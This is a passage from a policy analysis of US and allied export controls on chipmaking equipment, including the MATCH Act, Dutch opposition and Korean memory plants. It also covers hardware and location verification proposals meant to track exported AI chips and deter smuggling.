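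In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes tools that deposit thin layers of material on a wafer and etch parts of them away, and Nikon makes immersion machines that compete with ASML's. Japanese companies also make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Tokyo Electron for many of the same orders, so if only one government restricts sales, the orders can move to the other country's companies.

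South Korea matters mainly because SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory, which a Chinese AI chip would need even if its processor were made in China. CXMT, China's main DRAM producer, is trying to make its own high-bandwidth memory.

These sales are worth a lot of money. Chris McGuire, a former US official, says chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese one and the third largest American one. His figures appear among the endorsements in the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

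Washington can claim authority over much of this equipment through the foreign direct product rule, but it needs local help to enforce it. Dutch customs officers inspect what leaves the Netherlands, and Dutch prosecutors can search a Dutch company's offices. Washington's main threat is to cut off a company's access to American parts and software. It would probably hesitate to do that to ASML, because Intel, Micron and the TSMC factories in Arizona all need its machines.

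### The 2023 arrangement and its gaps

The United States acted alone when it restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022. It reportedly reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, but the three governments did not publish it. Two months later, the Netherlands and Japan each announced controls without mentioning China or an agreement with Washington. They probably hoped to avoid retaliation, according to *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

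Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, announced in a letter to parliament that the government would require licences for the most advanced immersion lithography machines and for some deposition tools (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). The government aimed to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid unwanted strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

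The Dutch trade minister would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The EU automatically adopts additions to that list. But Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia, a member, could block the proposal. The Netherlands therefore relied on a provision of EU law that lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023.

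Japan's controls began in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and heat treatment. They applied to every destination, so Japan did not have to single out China. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, expected little effect on Japanese companies' earnings. He also promised more public money for Rapidus, a partly state-backed company that is developing advanced chip production in Japan.

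The Netherlands later expanded its controls, partly under American pressure. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over shipments to advanced Chinese factories of two older ASML models that the Dutch rule did not cover. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to those models, and ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government was willing to defend this control as its own.

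However, Dutch officials decide on licences case by case, and ASML can still sell immersion machines to Chinese factories that make older chips, even though the same machines can help make advanced ones. Delay also let Chinese factories stock up, and by early 2024 they accounted for nearly half of ASML's sales of new machines.

The other large gap is servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even when they can no longer sell the same machine there. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the companies station staff at the factories full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think the most advanced tools would stop working within a year without this help.

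ChinaTalk doubts the effect would be so complete. Most of the engineers are Chinese, and the factories could hire them directly at higher pay. Parts would be a bigger problem, because the laser that lights a DUV machine wears out and replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply some. China could also replace many Japanese etching and deposition tools with its own, though not all at once.

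China can't fall back on domestic lithography machines, which meet only about 1% of its needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a critique of the latest American proposals. A ban on servicing would therefore hurt China most if it covered both ASML's machines and the lasers inside them, and would be much weaker if it left out the laser suppliers.

### Korean memory and Korean factories in China

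Washington has treated South Korea differently from the Netherlands and Japan. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it relied on American jurisdiction over Korean products. In the same package, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not South Korea, from its new claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made tools.

The H200 decision would also make the memory control hard for a Korean government to defend at home. The control restricts separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory, but not memory that a manufacturer has already joined to a processor, and each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of it. So when BIS approved H200 sales, it allowed Chinese companies to buy this memory inside an American product, while Korean companies still needed a licence to sell it to them separately.

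Seoul also has to think about Korean factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. All of these plants use American equipment, and Washington has changed the terms on which they can get it several times:

- **October 2022:** BIS gave both companies a one-year exemption from its new tool controls.
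- **October 2023:** It made their permission indefinite by naming the plants "validated end users", which may receive approved items without individual licences.
- **August 2025:** It announced that it would withdraw that status at the end of the year. It intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or upgrades.
- **December 2025:** It approved shipments for 2026 only.

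CSIS also describes one-year waivers that let the two companies import foreign DUV machines. The need to renew them gives Washington leverage every December. But a memory factory costs billions of dollars and runs for decades, and a government whose companies must ask for permission again each year has little reason to treat the arrangement as a partnership.

South Korea has commercial reasons to support some controls and oppose others. CSIS warns that cutting off equipment and servicing to CXMT and to YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, would worsen a global memory shortage in which prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. This would hurt memory buyers, including American AI companies, but Samsung and SK Hynix would gain from higher prices and a weaker Chinese rival. South Korea could therefore reasonably support strict limits on tools for Chinese memory makers while resisting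 limits on its own companies' plants.

### What happens if Washington retreats first

Whether shared controls last longer depends on what a partner does after another government loosens its own. Suppose Washington let Applied Materials and Lam Research sell advanced etching tools to SMIC again. If Japan kept its restrictions, Tokyo Electron would lose the orders and SMIC would get similar tools anyway. Japan's control would no longer do much, and its companies would press the government to loosen it too. Looser allied rules create the same pressure in the United States. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, complains that they put "American companies last". That complaint can be used to argue for loosening American rules as easily as for tightening foreign ones.

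Lithography is different because no American company makes machines comparable to ASML's. A Dutch ban on selling EUV machines would keep them out of China even if the United States dropped all its own controls, but the Dutch government would have to explain why ASML should give up sales when American companies no longer did. The risk of one country's retreat leading to another's is therefore greatest for tools that several countries make. For tools made in only one country, the risk depends more on how far that country shares the security concern.

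Shared controls have had one partial test. When Washington opened the Chinese market to the H200 in December 2025, the Netherlands did not respond by dropping its licence requirements for DUV machines. That is mildly encouraging, but Washington had loosened controls on chips, not on the tools that the 2023 deal covered. The deal also did nothing to stop the H200 decision. Washington's partners had made no commitment on finished chips and had no agreed way to object. Shared controls can deter an American retreat only if Washington has made commitments to its partners and would lose something by breaking them.

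### What the MATCH Act would require

The main bill on this subject in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, mostly aims to keep allies from retreating. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it with members of both parties on 2 April 2026, and Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim led a similar bill in the Senate.

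The House bill requires the head of BIS and the Secretary of State, working with the Energy and Defense Departments, to identify "chokepoint" equipment. This means tools that China and other adversaries cannot make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list must include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and tools that make the vertical connections through stacked chips, which high-bandwidth memory requires.

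Allies would have to block sales and servicing of this equipment throughout China. They would also have to block the supply or servicing of almost anything for certain factories, including those that make advanced chips and any that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or the chipmaker Hua Hong has ever owned or controlled. If an ally did not act, Washington would impose the limits itself. Its rules would cover foreign products with any controlled American content or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology, which would include almost every modern chipmaking machine.

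The bill as introduced sets the following timetable. The dates assume that the president signs it on 20 December 2026.

| Time after enactment | Date | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 18 February 2027 | Officials send Congress a list of chokepoint equipment and covered factories, then update it yearly |
| 90 days | 20 March 2027 | They brief Congress on the negotiations, possible incentives and which allies have not acted |
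| 150 days | 19 May 2027 | They certify that all supplier allies have matching controls, or name those that do not and extend American controls to them |
| Up to 240 days | 17 August 2027 | The final deadline, if officials use a single waiver of up to 90 days |
| 5 years | 20 December 2031 | The Act expires |

To use the waiver, officials must certify that delay serves national security and that allies are taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The Defense and Energy Secretaries must agree.

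Once an ally has matching controls, officials may lift the American controls on its exports. If they later determine that the ally has materially weakened its rules, they must reimpose the American controls within 60 days. This would give the Netherlands or Japan more reason not to weaken their rules. However, the 60 days start only when officials make that determination, and the bill sets no deadline for it. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could decline to make one.

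Existing factories in China are exempt from the countrywide ban as long as their owners are based outside the countries of concern. That should protect the current Samsung and SK Hynix plants, though not new ones. The protection may be incomplete, because another clause covers factories whose owners have joint ventures or research agreements with Chinese toolmakers, and it does not repeat the exemption. In December 2025, China introduced a rule that requires chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. A Korean company that worked closely with a Chinese toolmaker to meet that requirement might bring its plant under American restrictions.

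The House text has a five-year limit, so ChinaTalk overstates the case when it says the controls would be "almost immutable" if the bill passes. The bill would still bind the next president for nearly three years, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on the best chips may lapse before that president takes office.

ChinaTalk also regards the House and Senate bills as identical in substance, with the Senate putting more emphasis on positive incentives. But according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, the Senate version would require controls on foreign equipment only if officials had exhausted diplomacy and further delay would materially undermine national security. This may be an important difference, because it would let an administration avoid acting by finding that talks could continue.

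By early December 2026 the negotiators on the defence bill had softened the MATCH Act. Eastland reports that ASML and other companies would need American permission to service restricted tools already in China, rather than being banned outright from doing so. The Act kept its general plan of negotiating first and imposing controls afterwards. Without the final text, it is unclear whether BIS would have to apply a particular standard to requests for permission.

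The change could make the controls much less durable. Under the introduced bill, officials would have refused servicing as a matter of policy. If the final law only requires a licence, a president who wanted a trade deal with China could approve every request. BIS would again have discretion over whether to close the gap that many supporters most wanted to close.

### Dutch opposition

The Dutch government has opposed the bill all year. In May 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told a member of parliament that he accepted the security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology but rejected American jurisdiction over Dutch exports (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He, the prime minister and the foreign minister had already raised the issue when they accompanied the king and queen to the United States. In June Sjoerdsma took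 his objections to Washington, where he met the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress (The Standard, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*).

Dutch objections became sharper as the bill gained support. In November a spokesperson for the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the Dutch aim was to stop the bill from passing. A day later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The softer servicing provision, if it survives, would partly address that warning. It would not resolve the complaint about sovereignty, because a Dutch company would still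 need Washington's permission to repair a Dutch machine in China.

The bill's sponsors reply that diplomacy comes first and that allies have had years to act. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, accuses foreign suppliers of free-riding on American restrictions. That fairly describes the servicing gap, but it does not show that threats are the best way to close it.

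### Coercion and its limits

The precedent from 1982 is discouraging. President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, but European governments told companies to carry on, and he withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is limited, because Washington has been negotiating over chip tools for years and the Dutch and Japanese have mainly commercial interests at stake. It also argues that a dispute over chip tools is unlikely to do much harm to alliances that have survived threats to annex Greenland. These points are plausible, but the 1982 dispute ended because the president could back down, and the MATCH Act would make that much harder for as long as it remained in force.

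CSIS objects that the Netherlands and Japan cannot legally control goods that are not on the Wassenaar list, and that joining a smaller group to restrict DUV machines would require extensive legislative work. The first claim is wrong as stated, because both countries went beyond the list in 2023. In a commentary that year, CSIS described going beyond the list as "more difficult, though not impossible" under EU rules. Emily Benson was an author of both pieces.

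Sjoerdsma makes a better legal argument. He told parliament that EU rules require export controls to be neutral between countries and officials to judge each application on its merits. Refusing every Chinese application in advance is hard to reconcile with those rules. The House bill leaves some room for compromise by accepting "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". The Netherlands could keep its neutral rules and refuse applications for particular Chinese factories on security grounds. American officials would then have to accept a record of refusals instead of a formal ban.

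ASML's business in China is another obstacle. CSIS puts China's share of the company's 2025 revenue at 27%, Zhang puts it at 29.1% of sales, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33%. The figures may differ partly because some include servicing. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing would cost 14–15% of revenue and 16–17% of operating income, according to IO+. He also argues that the restrictions would push China to develop competing machines sooner. China was already trying to develop them, as its domestic purchasing rule shows, so it is hard to know how much the bill would speed this up.

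The sponsors answer the commercial objection by pointing out that American toolmakers have already accepted similar losses. That may persuade Congress, but it gives a Dutch minister no reason to accept them, whereas money or market access might. The House bill requires officials to describe possible incentives to Congress after 90 days, but it provides none. Japan's support for Rapidus in 2023 suggests that governments find these controls easier to adopt when they can offer their own industry something in return.

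Chinese retaliation would hit the allies as well as the United States. CSIS cites the case of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took control of the company in 2025, partly because of American pressure, and China retaliated. The resulting shortage of basic chips shut down Honda factories in Mexico. *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026) describes a newer Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial laws, including a list of foreign organisations that help carry them out. ASML could face American penalties if it serviced a machine and Chinese ones if it refused. The decree would apply less clearly to a refusal under Dutch law, although China also threatened the Netherlands over its national controls in 2023.

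ChinaTalk suggests that a law from Congress could reduce the anger, because the president could tell Beijing that he had no choice. It cites the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which linked Soviet trade privileges to emigration and, it says, drew little reaction. But the Soviet Union rejected its trade agreement with the United States early the following year, which weakens the example. Even if a law gave an American president an excuse, it would not give the Dutch government one.

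The shortage of negotiators may be the most practical problem. CSIS reports that BIS has lost many experienced staff, restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back its contacts with foreign governments. The MATCH Act would help by making the State Department jointly responsible, but specialists in chipmaking tools are hard to replace in five months. In 2022 and 2023, Japan's tool controls took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch rule took effect 329 days after them. Both delays are longer than the 240 days the MATCH Act allows even with its waiver, and the new demands are larger.

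Controls that depend on American jurisdiction are also vulnerable to different political changes than controls in allies' own laws. They can survive a change of government in The Hague, but they weaken everywhere at once if Washington stops enforcing them. A Dutch law can stay in force when Washington changes its policy, unless the Dutch repeal it. Controls would last longest if each supplier country had its own law, with American jurisdiction in reserve. The MATCH Act could help to bring that about if its deadline persuaded allies to pass such laws. If it led them to refuse, Washington would have only its own jurisdiction, which the next few administrations would have to keep enforcing against their partners' will.

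### Which form of agreement would last

The Wassenaar Arrangement has legitimacy, and changes to its control list pass straight into EU law. But Russia can block its decisions, which makes it a poor place to agree on controls aimed mainly at China. Its members also make their own licensing decisions, so even a control on the common list would not commit any of them to refuse a particular sale.

A small group of supplier countries could act faster. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would form the core, joined by South Korea, which makes memory chips, and Germany, which makes components that ASML needs. They could agree on a list of controlled tools, share intelligence about Chinese buyers and update the list as technology changed. The 2023 deal was an informal version of this. Its secrecy made it easier to accept, but also prevented parliaments and the public from knowing when a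 member had not met its commitments.

A treaty would be more formal but not necessarily much harder to leave. The Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote, which could take years, yet American presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without asking Congress. A treaty would also need a simple way to update its technical limits, or it would soon cover the wrong machines. It would probably be worth the effort only if the parties also wrote its main obligations into their own laws.

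Matching national laws take longer to arrange than an informal deal, but each government can justify its own law to its voters, and if one country repeals its law, the others stay in force. The United States has already tried rewarding countries that match its controls. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, and allowed licence-free exports to countries that adopted equivalent rules. A similar offer for DUV machines and servicing would be less attractive to ASML, which would lose far more business in China. Subsidies, or guaranteed orders from factories in allied countries, might have to make up part of that loss.

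The most promising combination seems to be a small group that agrees on the list and national laws that enforce it. Washington would still need to make a commitment about its own conduct. Under the MATCH Act as introduced, an ally that weakens its rules faces renewed American controls, but an ally has no remedy if the United States licenses sales that its partners have refused. The governments could agree to give one another several months' notice before loosening a shared control, and to explain the decision to their legislatures. Notice would not stop a determined president, but it would give the allies and Congress time to object before the equipment shipped.

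## The case for verification built into chips and data centres

Statutes and agreements with allies determine who may receive a chip, but someone still has to check where it went. BIS licenses a shipment to a data centre in Malaysia based on documents, and after delivery it relies on the exporter, the buyer and an occasional inspection to learn where the chips are. Supporters of hardware verification want chips and servers to supply some of this evidence automatically. Automatic checks need fewer inspectors, less help from foreign governments and less trust in companies that profit from the sale. They should therefore keep working if an agency loses staff or an ally becomes less willing to help.

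Smugglers can fool inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out replica servers that did not work, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of real ones that had already gone to China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A replica with the right sticker would still fail a cryptographic challenge that only the real chip can answer.

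Sellers' assurances are also hard to check. Jensen Huang said in autumn 2026 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The United States and Singapore were investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Outsiders had no easy way to confirm Huang's count.

Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor" and says the diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have already discovered, and verification is meant to find the rest.

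### From counting chips to limiting their use

The proposals range from counting chips to controlling what they can do. More capable mechanisms usually depend more on the chip itself, so the strongest would take longest to introduce and would not cover most chips already in use.

| Mechanism | What it can do | What it needs | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory reports and inspections | Show that listed chips were on site on a given day | Staff and access to the site | Covered |
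| Location verification | Show that a running chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Software and a network of trusted servers | Recent models, if the owner installs an update |
| Cryptographic attestation | Show that a reply came from a particular genuine chip | A secret key inside the chip | Models that already have a suitable key |
| Usage licences that expire | Stop or slow a chip when its licence runs out | New security circuits and a licensing authority | Mostly missed |
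| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Enforce agreed rules on how chips are used | A second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Missed |

Inventories and inspections need no new technology. A data centre lists its chips by serial number, and an inspector checks a sample against the list. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective, but would reserve them mainly for risky exports because the visits are invasive and expensive. They give document checks a low rating because companies can forge papers. Video inspections get a medium rating, partly because a company could use AI to fake the footage.

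They also suggest a less familiar check, in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A small sample can expose a large diversion. If a tenth of a company's chips are missing, a random request for 30 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the chance is about 26%.

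Sending a few chips away should not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty ones. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The scheme would be more work for the government. BIS would need a register of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

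### Finding a chip from the speed of its replies

Location verification is evidence of where a chip is. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a "landmark" server, a trusted computer in a known place. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives 1 ms after the landmark sent its message, the two signals together covered at most 200 km, so the chip is no more than 100 km away:

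maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

This is only an upper limit. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and the chip and network equipment take time to handle the message, so a chip with a round trip of 1 ms might be only 30 km away. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance of each one.

Suppose BIS has approved a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, so a signal would need at least 19 ms to get there and back. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply from the chip within 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km and cannot be in China. A reply after 40 ms would prove very little, because a slow local network could cause the same delay. The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within little more than 1 ms.

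The timing would not show where the chip is if another device could reply in its place. Location verification therefore also relies on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity cryptographically. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip holds, and the landmark checks the signature. The number is different each time, so an old reply cannot be reused. Attestation can also show whether a chip is running approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it, but it cannot locate the chip by itself.

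A fast, signed reply is better evidence of a chip's location than an internet address. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips, including 32 of the powerful B300s, on exposed systems with addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA reports that Lava cautioned that internet traffic can pass through China even when the hardware is elsewhere. Fast replies to landmarks in other countries would have shown which of the chips were outside China.

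Location checks have important limits, though. They show where a chip was when it replied, but not who was using it or for what. A Chinese company that rents a cluster in Malaysia would pass the check because the chips are in Malaysia. Chips that are in a crate, switched off or disconnected cannot reply, so a diversion in transit would show up only when the chips failed to report from their approved site. A missing reply could also mean a broken cable. A well-resourced opponent might interfere with the network or compromise a landmark to produce a misleading result, although a dense network of landmarks makes this harder.

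Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, a figure it took from Tech Times, which had cited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km). Either level of accuracy is usually enough to identify a country, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

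Using landmarks to verify chips' location is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. By comparison, the administration requested $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal 2027. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

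These costs come from earlier work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald's think tank, which has promoted the idea since 2024. Other sources offer some support. CSET concluded in September 2026 that a signal-based system was the cheapest of the main options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Google already tracks its own AI chips, according to two people with knowledge of its operations cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But Google runs the data centres that house its chips, so tracking them is much easier than tracking chips owned by customers with something to hide.

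Some engineers would rather have neighbouring machines confirm one another's presence. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a system that detects only whether certain machines are still together. It would reveal less about honest customers, and a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. But that might not help much against diversion on the scale investigators suspect at Megaspeed.

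### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a version of this technology in Fleet Intelligence, a free tool introduced in December 2025. A customer installs a software agent in its data centre, and the agent sends telemetry (automatic measurements such as temperature, power use and workload) to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud service. The software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the code is open source and that the tool cannot disable a chip.

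The tool was almost useless against smuggling while it was voluntary, because smugglers could decline to install it. Nvidia then began to require it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

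Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is roughly a ninth of the number BIS approved for Chinese buyers alone between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia has not said what share of its chips in use the tool covers.

The announcement left out most of the details needed to enforce the requirement. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, did not say which models the requirement covers and did not explain what happens to an operator that refuses. Attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so a neocloud with older H100s or H200s cannot provide the strongest evidence. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Customers are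 supposed to use the tool to show BIS auditors where their chips are, so the checks still depend on BIS sending auditors.

Even so, the requirement weakens one of the industry's main arguments against a legal mandate. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the proposed requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But eight months after the association's objection, in the week that Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require tracking for a whole class of customers.

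Nvidia can drop a condition in its contracts whenever it wants. It announced this one under intense political pressure and could relax it when the pressure eases. Honest customers may not mind much. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells to data centres in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval, though he worried that the wider rules would slow sales to buyers who had already passed screening.

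### Licences that expire and rules that chips enforce

A usage licence could stop a missing chip from working, whereas inspections, location checks and attestation can reveal that it is missing but cannot disable it. The chip would contain a licensing authority's public key and run only with a current licence signed by that authority. The licence might last for a fixed time or allow a fixed amount of computing. An H100 at its full rated speed performs about 1.5 × 10²² 8-bit operations in 90 days, so a licence for that amount would last at least 90 days. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner obtained another. Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 requiring advanced chips to check for an operating licence, according to Infobae.

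Expiring licences would let the government act even after chips were delivered. If BIS approved a sale by mistake, the government could refuse to renew the licences on those chips. Smuggled chips would stop working when their licences ran out, even if nobody had found them.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would go further. A second, secure processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor all instructions and data passing in and out. It could enforce any rules the parties agreed on, such as a cap on total computation or on the number of chips that work together. The parties could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that one processor is easier to protect than many circuits but is also a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published a study of how much the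 extra processor would slow the chip.

James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, has proposed spreading the protection across the chip instead. As many as 10,000 small security blocks would each check licences and control essential circuits. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Their weakness is that they are physically exposed, with no single enclosure around them.

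The cheapest option would be to adapt the counters that the H100 already uses to record its own activity. But these are debugging tools that firmware can access, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a determined opponent.

### What could be ready within a year

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, assessed which of these ideas engineers could build. He reviewed policy and engineering research published mainly since 2022, combined overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. When sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. He did not test the mechanisms himself, so the ratings depend on the quality of the published evidence.

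Ansari found that the mechanisms that are ready mostly observe computing from outside the chip. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show which chips a customer used and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large computing site, though not whether it is training AI or simulating the weather. Metering inside the chip needs more research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work began in December 2026, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

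That may be too late to slow the spread of AGI. Ansari also warns that chipmaking may become less concentrated over the same period. If Chinese factories could supply competitive chips by 2032, secure processors in every American chip would cover much less of the world's compute.

Avellar and Grunewald ask the narrower question of what BIS could introduce in about a year under its existing regulatory framework. They rate ten mechanisms for maturity, effectiveness and how much access they require. They give their top effectiveness rating to site inspections, random return requests and location checks based on signal delay, none of which needs new chip hardware. They recommend running location checks continuously, following up suspicious results with a video inspection or a visit, and having BIS give the riskiest exports the closest attention.

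They doubt that BIS could do this alone, because it has a small budget and outdated technology. They would give much of the work to exporters and independent auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. Private auditors would also need protection from commercial pressure, since an auditor chosen and paid by the exporter has a reason to overlook problems.

Remote access requires different tools, because location checks don't show who is renting a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity a cloud company allots to each customer. Ansari describes software that used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. A customer could also divide a job among several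 providers so that no single provider would see all of it.

Chips already in use are a harder problem. A software update could add location checks to some of them, and engineers have demonstrated a basic version on the H100. Nvidia was also exploring support for its older generations in December 2025, according to TRT World. But someone has to install the update, and a company with smuggled chips will not do so voluntarily. Secure versions of expiring licences would probably not cover these chips at all. The gap should shrink as old chips fall further behind new ones, but a large stock of H100s will remain useful for years, especially for running trained models.

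American verification also cannot cover chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Tracking software in Nvidia's chips would not have revealed them. Better checks at the factory would have been more useful, because the failure was in not identifying the real customer before manufacture.

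### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, part of the same defence package as the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts, would turn verification from a company policy into a legal duty. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) followed in July with a later deadline and slightly softer wording. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, offered further versions in August 2025 and June 2026.

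| Version | What exported chips must have | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days |
| House draft, July 2025 | The same, but the mechanisms must "secure" the chip instead of coming fitted to it | One year |
| House amendment, August 2025 | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | One year |
| House amendment, June 2026 | A mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a prohibited destination | One year |

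Accounts of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 contradict each other. ZDNet Korea (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes it as light regulation that does not require companies to include location tracking or a remote shut-off, and lets existing security practices count. Asianet Newsable, relaying a release from the House's select committee on China, lists location verification as a requirement.

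Both descriptions can be true, because "location verification" need not involve electronic tracking. Under the U.S. House's June text, an exporter could comply through periodic audits at the customer's site, signals to a landmark server, or any other method that the Commerce Department finds reliable. An American company that keeps control of its chips abroad could instead certify that it has accounted for all of them. Of the methods named, only the signals require anything from the chip itself. In December, Eastland described the version for the final defence bill as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that exporters would still have a choice.

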